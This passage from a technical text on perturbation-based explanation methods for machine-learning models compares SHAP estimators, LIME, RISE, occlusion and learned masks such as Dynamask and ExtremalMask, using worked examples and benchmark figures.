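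*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) studied these errors. KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows, but nobody had proved that they are unbiased for a finite sample. When Covert and Lee explained one prediction from census data 250 times, almost all the error was random variation rather than bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, but they recommend the original because the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy on their four datasets.

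### Choosing masks more efficiently

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It restores the parts one by one in a random order, records each part's credit, and averages the credits over several orders. One order takes M + 1 model runs and gives every part one credit. The estimate is unbiased, and a part that never matters always scores exactly zero. But with 72 superpixels, 1,000 runs cover only 13 complete orders, so each score is an average of 13 credits. KernelSHAP uses every run to estimate all the scores, which usually makes it more accurate for the same number of runs.

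Paired sampling runs each mask together with its complement, which keeps only the parts the mask removes. In Covert and Lee's experiments, this reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works. Any v is the sum of an odd component, [v(S) − v(D∖S)]/2, and an even component, [v(S) + v(D∖S)]/2. The even component has no effect on Shapley values, because the credit it gives a part in any order cancels the credit it gives that part in the reverse order. Pairing removes the even component from the calculation, so it no longer adds noise to the scores.

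Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because two runs give only one measurement of the odd component. But unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset Fumagalli and colleagues tested.

Leverage SHAP changes how mask sizes are chosen. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) calculated each mask's leverage, which is how much it can influence the regression. Sampling masks in proportion to their leverage means choosing a size between 1 and M − 1 with equal probability, then choosing a random set of that size. With 72 superpixels, about 24% of the masks keep between 28 and 44 of them, compared with 10% for KernelSHAP. The method also uses pairing and avoids repeating masks. On eight tabular datasets, its average error was about half that of the SHAP package's optimised KernelSHAP.

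Musco and Witter prove that a number of runs roughly proportional to M log M is enough for a nearly optimal regression. The accuracy of the scores also depends on how well an additive function fits v, so a model with strong interactions needs more runs. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many runs are sufficient for the usual random error to dominate. This number grows as M log² M for Leverage SHAP and M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP, though fewer runs may be enough.

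More recent estimators also model the interactions. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the strongest interactions and includes them in the regression. RegressionMSR also fits trees, then corrects their Shapley values for what the trees missed. One benchmark uses an image transformer with a 4 × 4 grid of patches, where running all 65,536 masks gives the exact Shapley values. The table shows the estimators' errors after about 1,700 model runs.

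| Estimator | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

All these methods draw masks without regard to which parts have mattered so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs of earlier runs to choose the next masks. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and runs the pair of masks expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Averaged over 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it sometimes needed only about half as many runs as OddSHAP. Its results were less uniform on the three image models, where it was nearly always best on a ResNet18 but often second or third on a DINOv2 transformer.

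Choosing the masks also takes time. ShapleyOG is worth using when a model run takes about a tenth of a second or longer, but if a run takes only a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner.

Amortised estimators do most of their computation in a training phase. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a second network to predict the Shapley values of any input, using the KernelSHAP regression as its training objective. Each explanation then takes a single pass through that network. This makes sense for someone who must explain thousands of images from one model, but for a handful, training takes more computation than it saves. The explainer network can also be wrong about an unusual image, and repeating the explanation won't reveal the error because its output is the same every time.

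### Other explainers called SHAP

Several methods with SHAP in their name don't sample masks in this way. Deep SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, passes contributions backwards through a network's layers and combines the Shapley values of simple components. It is fast, but it treats the network's non-linear components as if they were linear. GradientSHAP averages the network's gradients at random points between the input and reference inputs. Neither works on a black box, and for most deep networks neither gives the exact Shapley values of the masking function v.

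Partition SHAP works on a black box. It divides the image in half, then keeps dividing each part until it reaches small blocks. It splits the credit between the two halves first, then splits each half's share among the blocks inside it. The scores are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the parts of a block stay together. This needs far fewer model runs, but the scores depend on where the cuts are made, and the cuts don't follow the outlines of objects in the picture.

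A study that reports only "SHAP" on images does not specify which quantity it computed. The SHAP package's general-purpose explainer chooses Partition SHAP for images, so a "SHAP map" of a photograph often contains Owen values for rectangles. To run KernelSHAP on superpixels, the user must supply the segmentation and the masking function. In Captum, the user chooses among KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, GradientSHAP and a version of Deep SHAP.

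### Sharing model runs across a forecast

A model that forecasts several values needs a separate set of scores for each one. For example, a weather model might use 24 hourly values of 14 measurements to predict the temperature in each of the next 24 hours. If each input value is a part, there are 336 parts, and each needs a score for every forecast hour, which makes 8,064 scores in total.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, compute all these scores from the same model runs:

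1. Replace all 336 values with their training averages and run the model.
2. Restore the values one at a time in random order, running the model after each.
3. After each run, record how much the squared error changed at every forecast hour, and credit the change to the value just restored.
4. Repeat with the order reversed, average the two credits, and continue with further pairs of orders.

One order takes 337 runs and gives a credit for every combination of input value and forecast hour, 8,064 in total. Measuring each credit separately would take 16,128 runs. One order needs fewer because consecutive steps share a run and each run produces the whole forecast.

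TempShap explains errors instead of predictions, so it works only once the true values are known. A positive score means keeping the value made the forecast more accurate. Replacing the error with the forecast in step 3 gives ordinary prediction scores with the same amount of computation.

In a synthetic test, Zhao and colleagues planted signals centred on time steps 9 and 17 of two series. TempShap located them at 9.4 and 16.4 using three pairs of orders, which took as many runs as a method that disturbs one value at a time. WindowSHAP's time windows could not separate the two signals.

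On real data, the accuracy of the individual scores depended heavily on the model. The table gives their typical error relative to a reference computed with 128 pairs. The unpaired columns use the same number of runs, but with independent orders.

| Forecasting model | 1 pair | 32 pairs | Unpaired, budget of 1 pair | Unpaired, budget of 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, recurrent network | 22% | 4% | 60% | 11% |
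| Weather, linear model | 0% | 0% | 67% | 12% |
| Exchange rates, transformer | 175% | 36% | 164% | 40% |

For the linear model, a single pair of orders, one the reverse of the other, gives exact SHAP values because the squared error of a linear forecast contains only single effects and interactions between two values. If values i and j interact, j comes before i in exactly one of the two orders, so i gets half the interaction. The transformer also has interactions among three or more values, which one pair cannot divide exactly.

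Summaries, such as the average time of influence, take fewer runs to estimate than individual scores. In eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, a single pair located that average to within a quarter of a time step.

TempShap also handled redundancy better than removing one value at a time. When two series were nearly identical copies of one signal, TempShap assigned the pair 104% of their joint effect, compared with 50% for single removals. But when Zhao and colleagues treated each whole series as one part, exact Shapley values assigned the same pair 347%. Both results satisfy efficiency, which fixes only the total over all parts, not the pair's share.

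TempShap's advantage in deletion tests depended on what replaced the deleted values. When the test used averages, as TempShap does, its ranking beat the ranking from single removals in 26 of 27 model runs. When the test used values that were plausible given the rest of the input, it did so in only 11.

### How many model runs are enough

As with RISE, halving the random error takes four times as many runs. The table compares two budgets with the number of possible masks.

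| Parts | All masks | 10 runs per part | 100 runs per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 72 | 5 × 10²¹ | 720 | 7,200 |
| 336 | 10¹⁰¹ | 3,360 | 33,600 |

With about ten parts, it is best to run every mask, which avoids sampling error. When there are too many parts for that, ten runs per part is a rough minimum. Musco and Witter tested this budget on a crime dataset with 101 features. Their results correspond to a typical error, relative to the overall size of the scores, of 34% for basic KernelSHAP, 15% for the SHAP package's version and 12% for Leverage SHAP. With errors of this size, it may be possible to identify the strongest parts but not to rank similar ones. The comparison of estimators on the image transformer used about 100 runs per part.

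A few dozen masks are not enough for 72 superpixels, because the regression has 72 coefficients and one constraint, which leaves 71 unknowns. With 50 masks, infinitely many sets of scores fit the outputs perfectly, and the software picks one by a rule such as the smallest sum of squares. The map still looks normal and its scores add up correctly. Captum's KernelSHAP uses only 25 samples by default, while the SHAP package's version uses 2,048 plus two per part.

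Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule, so the user doesn't have to guess the number of runs in advance. The estimator tracks the standard deviation of each score as it runs, and stops when the largest is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The user can also estimate how many runs this will take. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 runs, reaching 1% will take about 25 times as many, or 25,000 in total. If that would take too long, the user can merge some parts or accept a less precise ranking.

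These figures assume one model run per mask. If KernelSHAP fills the removed parts from 50 training examples and averages the outputs, each mask takes 50 runs, so 7,200 masks for one photograph take 360,000 runs.

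## The same prediction scored by four methods

When occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP use the same parts, replacement and class, they all summarise the same function v. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that each of their scores is then a weighted sum of values of v. The methods differ only in the weights, but that difference is enough to reverse a ranking.

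### Which masks each method uses

For an input with 50 parts, the methods remove very different numbers of parts at a time:

| Method | Parts removed per mask |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 |
| LIME | about 25, give or take 4 |
| RISE, keep probability 0.9 | about 5, give or take 2 |
| RISE, keep probability 0.5 | about 25, give or take 4 |
| RISE, keep probability 0.1 | about 45, give or take 2 |
| KernelSHAP | anything from 1 to 49, most often 1 or 49 |

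The SHAP kernel gives a total weight of 1 to the masks that keep one part, and the same to those that keep 49. The roughly 10¹⁴ masks that keep 25 parts have a total weight of only 0.08, so KernelSHAP rarely draws the masks LIME relies on, which keep about half the parts. LIME has practically no chance of producing one of occlusion's masks, because the probability that it removes exactly one part is about 1 in 2 × 10¹³.

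*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) observes that LIME draws most of its masks from those that count least in the Shapley formula. This is true of each mask individually, but the formula gives every set size the same total weight. A half-full mask counts for little because it shares that weight with many other masks of the same size.

### Three lions and a strip of grass

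Suppose a photograph has four parts, three lions (A, B and C) and a strip of grass (D). The classifier's output for "lion" is 0.9 if at least one lion is visible, plus 0.1 if the grass is visible. The output is therefore 1.0 for the full photograph and 0 when every part is replaced. The table uses all 16 masks, so none of the differences between the methods come from sampling.

| Method | Each lion | Grass | Sum of the four scores |
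|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SHAP | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.775 |
| LIME, default weights, no ridge penalty | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.26 |
| RISE, keep probability 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.8875 | not meaningful |

Occlusion and default LIME both rank the grass first. A user who looked only at these two maps might conclude that the classifier recognises lions by the grass, even though the lions account for nine tenths of the output.

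A lion affects the output only when the other two are missing. Occlusion never removes the other two, so each lion scores 0. SHAP restores regions in random order, and a given lion comes before the other two a third of the time, so it scores 0.9/3 = 0.3. Half of all masks remove any given lion, so a quarter remove both of the others, and equal-weight LIME gives 0.9/4 = 0.225. The grass adds 0.1 whatever else is visible, so these three methods all give it 0.1.

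LIME's default weights are 1 for the full photograph, 0.87 for masks that keep three parts, 0.50 for two, 0.14 for one and 0.0003 for none. Only the empty mask and the one that keeps just the grass remove all three lions. Together they make up 12.5% of the total weight when all masks count equally, but only 1.7% under the default weights. The regression therefore gives little weight to the only cases that reveal the lions' effect. The grass's coefficient falls slightly below 0.1 because a linear surrogate can't fit the lions' joint effect exactly, and some of the misfit shifts that coefficient.

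This reversal depends on the small number of parts. If the photograph had another 46 parts that made no difference to the prediction, most masks would keep about half the parts and get similar weights. Each lion would then score about 0.21 and the grass about 0.10, close to the equal-weight result. Default LIME is therefore more likely to behave like occlusion when a recording has a handful of segments than when an image has dozens of superpixels.

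RISE's scores look very different because they are average outputs instead of differences. When lion A is kept, the average is 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95. When the grass is kept, at least one lion is visible in seven of eight masks, so the average is 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 = 0.8875. The average over all masks is 0.8375, so a lion scores 0.1125 above the background and the grass scores 0.05 above it. These differences are exactly half the equal-weight LIME scores.

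RISE can also rank the grass first. With keep probability p, each lion scores 0.9(1 − p)³ above the background and the grass scores 0.1(1 − p) above it, so the grass scores higher than the lions when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.8, each lion scores 0.007 above the background and the grass scores 0.02.

### When all three lions are needed

Now suppose the classifier outputs 1 only if all three lions are visible, and the grass has no effect.

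| Method | Each lion | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 1/3 | 0 |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | 1/4 | 0 |
| LIME, default weights, no ridge penalty | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| RISE, keep probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

As with two lions, occlusion credits each lion with the whole effect. SHAP gives the credit to whichever lion is restored last. Each lion is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Equal-weight LIME gives each lion a coefficient of 1/4. The three superpixels that divided a shape between them received the same coefficient, because that detector also needed all its pieces. Default LIME gives a higher coefficient because its weights favour nearly complete photographs, where removing a lion lowers the prediction most.

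It also gives 0.02 to grass that never changes the output. More samples would not remove this error, because the calculation already uses every mask. RISE's 1/8 for the grass is the average output over all masks, so a RISE score means little until the user subtracts that average.

### A surrogate can miss the prediction it explains

Neither LIME nor equal weighting requires the surrogate to match the model on the original input. In the first example, the equal-weight surrogate has an intercept of 0.45, and adding the four coefficients gives the full photograph an impossible likelihood of 1.225. The model's output is 1.0. LIME's default weights reduce the estimate to 1.04. KernelSHAP avoids this by forcing the surrogate to match the model exactly on the full and empty masks.

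Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically failed to reproduce the model's prediction at the explained input. They propose a surrogate that must match this prediction and has at most k non-zero coefficients. LIME, which does not have to match it, sometimes had a lower average error on altered inputs.

The constrained surrogates did better on a different measure, which Koriche and colleagues call relevance. It considers the altered inputs to which the surrogate gives the same score as the original, and measures whether the model's output on them stays close to the original prediction. Their framework is designed to optimise this measure, so the result is stronger evidence that the framework works as intended than that LIME fails at its own goal.

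### What LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui also derived a formula for the limit of LIME's coefficients. The formula is linear in the model, so if a network's output is the sum of two simpler functions, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. This is why the lions and the grass could be analysed separately in the example.

For a model that is itself linear in the pixels, the coefficient of superpixel j is

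βⱼ = Σ λᵤ(ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j,

where λᵤ is the model's coefficient for the pixel, ξᵤ its value and ξ̄ᵤ its replacement. The kernel width ν doesn't appear, so how local the user tries to make LIME has no effect. Occlusion and SHAP give the same scores for such a model, and RISE's scores above background are proportional to them.

With a very wide kernel, all masks get the same weight, and the limit for any model becomes

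βⱼ = E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x) | zⱼ = 0],

the average output with the part kept minus the average output with it removed. In game theory this is the Banzhaf value. It averages a part's effect over every set of the other parts with equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight.

At keep probability 1/2, the overall average is halfway between the two averages in the formula, so the Banzhaf value is twice the difference between the RISE score and the background. In the limit, RISE and wide-kernel LIME therefore rank the parts identically if they use the same hard masks and replacement. Any difference between their maps in practice comes from RISE's soft, shifted masks, different parts or replacements, LIME's weights and penalty, or sampling error.

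The Banzhaf value is close to zero when evidence is heavily duplicated. For the ten identical heartbeats that SHAP scored at 0.08 each, it is 0.8/2⁹ ≈ 0.0016 per beat, because a beat changes the prediction only when all nine others are missing. A run of 1,000 masks would include about one in which all ten beats are missing. LIME and RISE would therefore show an almost blank map for this recording, as occlusion does.

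Covert and colleagues point out that a suitable kernel can make LIME return Banzhaf values, Shapley values or occlusion scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* adds numerical evidence that LIME's own exponential kernel approaches the Banzhaf value when it is wide and occlusion when it is narrow. At the default settings, with 10 to 25 parts, LIME's results barely differed from the Banzhaf value in the comparison. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison adds up absolute differences between weights that are tiny with so many parts, and its image kernel is wider than the one Garreau and Mardaoui analyse.

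The same work shows how much a score can change when the model changes slightly. If two networks differ by at most 0.01 on every altered image, their occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ by at most 0.02, and their RISE scores by at most 0.01. RISE's smaller bound is no real advantage, because its scores above background are also half the size of Banzhaf values.

### How many images, and a link to gradients

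Garreau and Mardaoui also prove how many altered images are enough to reach a given accuracy. Their bound grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by at least 128. It also contains the factor exp(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width of 0.25. The bound establishes convergence but is too large to be useful for choosing how many altered images to generate. In their tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 were enough for the coefficients to match the theory closely.

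For smooth models, LIME's coefficients approximate the integrated gradients summed within each superpixel. Integrated gradients, which requires access to the network's gradients, averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the replacement image to the original, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images per model by comparing the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for random selection. At 0.35, the two methods share roughly two or three of their five superpixels, so the approximation is too loose to replace LIME on a large network. It fails completely for a random forest, whose output changes only in steps and therefore has zero gradient almost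 everywhere.

### How local can LIME be?

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured the distance between LIME's half-empty images and the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With each image treated as a vector of pixel values, the distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original. LIME's weights cannot make up for this, because they only change how much each image counts, and all the images are far from the original.

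They also blame LIME's instability on tiny weights, but they calculate those weights with a distance that grows with the number of removed superpixels, which isn't the default for images. A mask that removes 10 of 20 superpixels gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under that distance, but 0.50 under the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

Narrowing the kernel does create this problem. With 50 superpixels and a width of 0.05, a mask that removes half of them gets a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁸, and one that removes only 18 gets 3 × 10⁻⁴. The ridge penalty then outweighs all 1,000 altered images combined and pushes the coefficients towards zero. A narrow kernel would turn LIME into occlusion only if the sample included masks with a single superpixel removed, and LIME almost never draws those.

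Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, observed the same collapse on a table of wine measurements. With a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero, and raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking. Their solution is to fade parts instead of removing them:

1. For each part, draw a number z between 1 − σ and 1, where σ sets how local the explanation is.
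2. Multiply the part's pixels or measurements by z, which fades it towards black or zero.
3. Run the model on many such inputs and fit a linear surrogate, with every input counted equally.

With σ = 0.1, every part keeps at least 90% of its brightness. As σ approaches 0, the coefficients approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each part starts to fade.

The surrogates fitted much better than LIME's on most smooth models. The table gives R² for each method at its best σ. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate explains.

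| Data and model | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST digits, VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FordA sensor recordings, ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Star brightness curves, ResNet | 0.87 | 0.44 |

A good fit is easier on slightly faded inputs, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. Gaudel and colleagues got better evidence from classifiers whose important segments they could read off directly. For logistic regression on FordA, s-LIME's explanations covered 87% of these segments, compared with 73% for LIME's. On the star data, s-LIME's covered 81% and LIME's 75%.

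s-LIME has the opposite weakness to LIME's. For decision trees and other models that change only in steps, a small fade changes nothing and every score is zero. The best σ also varies between inputs. For three star curves explained on the same ResNet, it ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02.

A more local explanation does not detect duplicated evidence either. Suppose the lion classifier recognises any lion that is at least half visible, and the grass's contribution is proportional to its brightness. With σ = 0.1, s-LIME gives the lions 0 and the grass 0.1, the same as occlusion.

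*Green LIME* (2025) describes how to choose LIME's width as an open question, and advises a small width where the model is highly non-linear. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME and local Shapley values struggle to find the locally important variables when a model follows different rules in different regions.

### Errors and different questions

Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices: what a missing feature means, which reference the input is compared with, the path between them, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how credit is divided inside a network. The path and the credit rule matter mainly for methods that use gradients. They also compare the methods on nine mathematical properties. Exact Shapley values satisfy eight of these unconditionally. Occlusion and RISE don't satisfy efficiency, also called completeness, and LIME satisfies it only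 under certain conditions.

They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that users can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods made the same choices. This claim is too strong for methods that share v. If the parts' effects add up, occlusion, SHAP and LIME give the same scores when they use every mask, so a difference between their exact scores means that the parts interact. In the lion example, an occlusion score of 0 with a SHAP score of 0.3 suggests duplicated evidence, and an occlusion score of 1 with a SHAP score of 1/3 suggests that the parts are needed together.

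Each method therefore answers a different question:

| Question about a part | Method |
|---|---|
| Would the output fall if only this part were missing? | Occlusion |
| What is its share of the change from an empty input to the full one? | SHAP |
| How much does it add when about half the other parts are missing? | LIME with many parts, RISE at keep probability 1/2 |
| How fast does the output change as the part starts to fade? | s-LIME with a small σ |

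Scores that change with the random seed are errors, and so are coefficients that the ridge penalty has pushed to zero. The 0.02 that default LIME gives to irrelevant grass is also an error, but a small one. A correct score can also be misread, for example by taking occlusion's 0 to mean that the classifier ignores lions, or RISE's 0.8875 to mean that the grass is nearly as important as a lion.

If LIME filled the hidden parts of the image with mean colours and SHAP filled them with pieces of other photographs, the two methods explained different functions v, and their scores may disagree for reasons unrelated to interactions. With ten parts or fewer, there are at most 1,024 masks, so the user can rule out a difference in fill by running the model once on every mask and computing each method's scores from the same outputs.

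## Learning a mask instead of sampling many

LIME, RISE and SHAP draw most of their masks at random and combine the model's outputs into one score per part of the input. Learned-mask methods search for a single mask, using the model's output on each attempt to improve the next. Unlike Shapley values, the resulting set of parts can show what was sufficient for a prediction.

### Deletion and preservation

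Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, proposed two searches. A mask value m(u) of 1 keeps pixel u, a value of 0 replaces it with a strong blur, and values in between blur it partly. If f(m) is the model's output on the altered image, the deletion search minimises

f(m) + λ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)),

and the preservation search minimises

−f(m) + λ Σᵤ m(u).

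The first looks for a small region whose removal lowers the output, and the second looks for a small region that is enough to sustain it. λ sets the penalty for each pixel removed in the first case or kept in the second.

The table shows the deletion search on the earlier photograph of three lions and a strip of grass, with each part counted as one unit of area. The output is 0.9 if at least one lion is visible, and the grass adds 0.1.

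| Parts removed | Output | Objective at λ = 0.05 | Objective at λ = 0.2 | Objective at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grass | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| All three lions | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

At λ = 0.2 the best mask removes all three lions, so the search finds the duplicated evidence that occlusion missed. The best mask removes the whole picture at λ = 0.05 and nothing at λ = 0.4.

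The preservation search at λ = 0.2 keeps one of the three lions and removes everything else. The classifier could have used any of the three equally well, so which one the mask keeps depends on where the search starts.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally marks fewer pixels than preservation, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. The pattern reverses when the evidence is duplicated, as with the three lions. If all three lions were necessary, deletion would remove only one and preservation would keep all three.

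A real photograph has too many possible masks to compare, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent:

1. Start with a mask that blurs a circle in the centre, just large enough to suppress the score by 99%.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient, which shows how the objective would change with each mask value.
3. Move every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.
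4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 iterations.

The starting mask matters when evidence is duplicated. Like s-LIME, a search that starts from the intact photograph could miss the lions because fading them slightly may not change the output.

Fong and Vedaldi compare their 300 iterations with LIME's 5,000 altered images. However, each iteration also includes a backward pass to get the gradient, which isn't possible with a black box.

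### Masks that exploit artefacts

If every pixel has its own mask value, the search often finds a pattern that disrupts the network without covering the object. In one example from Fong and Vedaldi, the mask for a photograph of a cup added fine swirls along the rim. Another mask, meant to delete a pole, left it in place and added sharp edges to the sky. Both masks stopped the network from recognising the picture correctly, but neither showed what the network had relied on.

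Such patterns work because many tiny effects add up. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image can shift a class score by only 0.0002, together they can shift it by about 10 when all their effects are in the same direction. Random masks almost never produce such combinations, but gradient descent moves directly towards them. Replacing masked pixels with flat colours or noise makes the problem worse than blurring them does, because it creates sharp contrasts.

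Fong and Vedaldi's remedy is to make such patterns hard to draw. The mask has only 28 × 28 values, which they enlarge and blur to cover the image, and the objective becomes

λ₁ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σᵤ |∇m(u)|³ + the average of f over small random shifts,

where ∇m(u) is the difference between neighbouring mask values. The second term penalises jagged masks. The shifts, of up to three pixels, stop the mask from depending on exact alignment with the image.

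To check the result, they reduced the learned masks to simple black-and-white shapes and used them to replace parts of 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour. The scores fell quickly with all three, so the masks had located important regions rather than depending on one kind of replacement. They also found a case where the network had probably learned a misleading association. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce.

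The same penalties make small objects hard to find. On a set of about 20,000 photographs, the mask's strongest point fell on the named object 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for ordinary occlusion. This test measures plausibility, and Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method to do well on it, because a minimal mask may mark only part of an object or something in the background.

### Fixing the area in advance

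The output, the size of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit, so there is no principled way to set λ₁ and λ₂ or to compare masks made with different settings. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead lets the user choose the area a, the fraction of the image to keep, and searches for the mask of that area that gives the highest output.

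Their penalty for missing the target area is

R(m) = ‖sort(m) − r‖²,

where sort(m) lists the mask values in increasing order and r is a list of zeros followed by ones, with a fraction a of ones. For five parts and a = 0.4, r is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) gets a penalty of 0.10. A mask with every value at 0.4 has the same total area but gets a penalty of 1.2, so the formula favours clear decisions. It still needs a weight, but the weight can be as large as the computation tolerates, because the aim is to meet the target almost exactly.

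The mask is smooth because each value on a coarse grid spreads into a soft disc, and each pixel takes the highest value among the discs that cover it. Ordinary blurring would lower an isolated 1 to an intermediate value, while this method keeps it at 1.

Finding the smallest sufficient region means repeating the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and taking the smallest area whose output reaches that of the original image. In theory, no smaller mask can reach that output, but the search tests only the listed areas, and gradient descent may miss a better mask. Each search takes 1,600 iterations, so searching all six areas takes 9,600 per image.

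For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the output never fell as the area grew towards this smallest sufficient size. But a mask chosen to maximise the output can score higher than the full image, as happened when a mask kept about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine. Such a mask shows what raises the network's output most, which may differ from what produced the original prediction.

### Dynamask: a mask over time and channels

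Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) adapted the fixed-area mask to time series in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. Their method, Dynamask, gives each channel its own mask value at each time step. A hospital record with 31 channels and 48 hourly time steps has 1,488 mask values.

The replacement comes from the same channel at neighbouring times, and can be a moving average, an average of past values only, or a blur along the time axis. Suppose three successive blood-pressure readings are 90, 60 and 90, and the moving average covers each reading and one step on either side. A mask value of 0 for the middle reading replaces 60 with 80, and a value of 0.5 gives 70. The dip shrinks but the general level stays, so the mask tests whether the prediction depends on the dip.

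Dynamask minimises

E(m) + λₐ ‖sort(m) − r‖² + λ_c Σ |m(t+1, i) − m(t, i)|.

E(m) measures how far the prediction moves from the original, as a squared error for forecasts or a cross-entropy for classes, so exceeding the original output brings no benefit. The second term is the area penalty from extremal perturbations. The third penalises jumps between consecutive time steps t in the same channel i. All mask values start at 0.5, and λₐ typically grows a thousandfold during the search, so the method first finds useful cells and then pushes their mask values towards 0 or 1. A deletion version instead replaces the chosen cells and maximises the error.

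Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a formula that sums the squares of a few known cells in a table of 50 channels and 50 time steps. They measured precision, the share of marked cells that the formula uses, and recall, the share of cells the formula uses that the method marks. All methods had a precision of about 1. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few channels mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, while occlusion, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values all scored 0.14.

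Most of this gap may come from the measure. It rescales the scores from 0 to 1 and averages recall over every threshold, which favours masks with values near 0 or 1. If the formula squares readings of 3 and 1, occlusion with zeros correctly scores them 9 and 1. After rescaling, the reading of 1 scores only 0.11 and counts as missed at most thresholds, even if every irrelevant reading scores zero.

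The next test, which gives better evidence, used series in which a hidden state determined which of two channels controlled the label at each of 200 time steps. A recurrent network learned to predict the label. One third of the cells mattered. Dynamask marked 32% of them and integrated gradients 87%. On a measure that depends only on how the methods rank the cells, Dynamask's lead was small, 0.93 to 0.91, and every other method scored 0.85 or less.

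Finally, they explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records. They replaced the cells each method chose with the patient's own averages. Replacing Dynamask's cells changed the predictions most, but a later rerun with corrected code did not reproduce this advantage.

### ExtremalMask: learning the replacement too

A local average is a poor replacement when a signal repeats. Suppose a series has regular spikes and the model reacts only to an unusually large one at the end. Averaging away an ordinary spike leaves an unnatural gap that the model may react to. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) therefore trains a small network together with the mask to produce the replacement r. Ideally, the network would fill the gap with another ordinary spike.

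The method, ExtremalMask, minimises

E(m, r) + λ₁ Σ |m| + λ₂ Σ |r|.

It drops Dynamask's target area, because finding a good one means training several masks. Without the last term, the network could copy the input into r and the mask could fall to zero everywhere. The prediction would stay the same, but the explanation would mark no cell as important.

Enguehard varied the two penalties on the hidden-state data:

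| λ₁, on the mask | λ₂, on the replacement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

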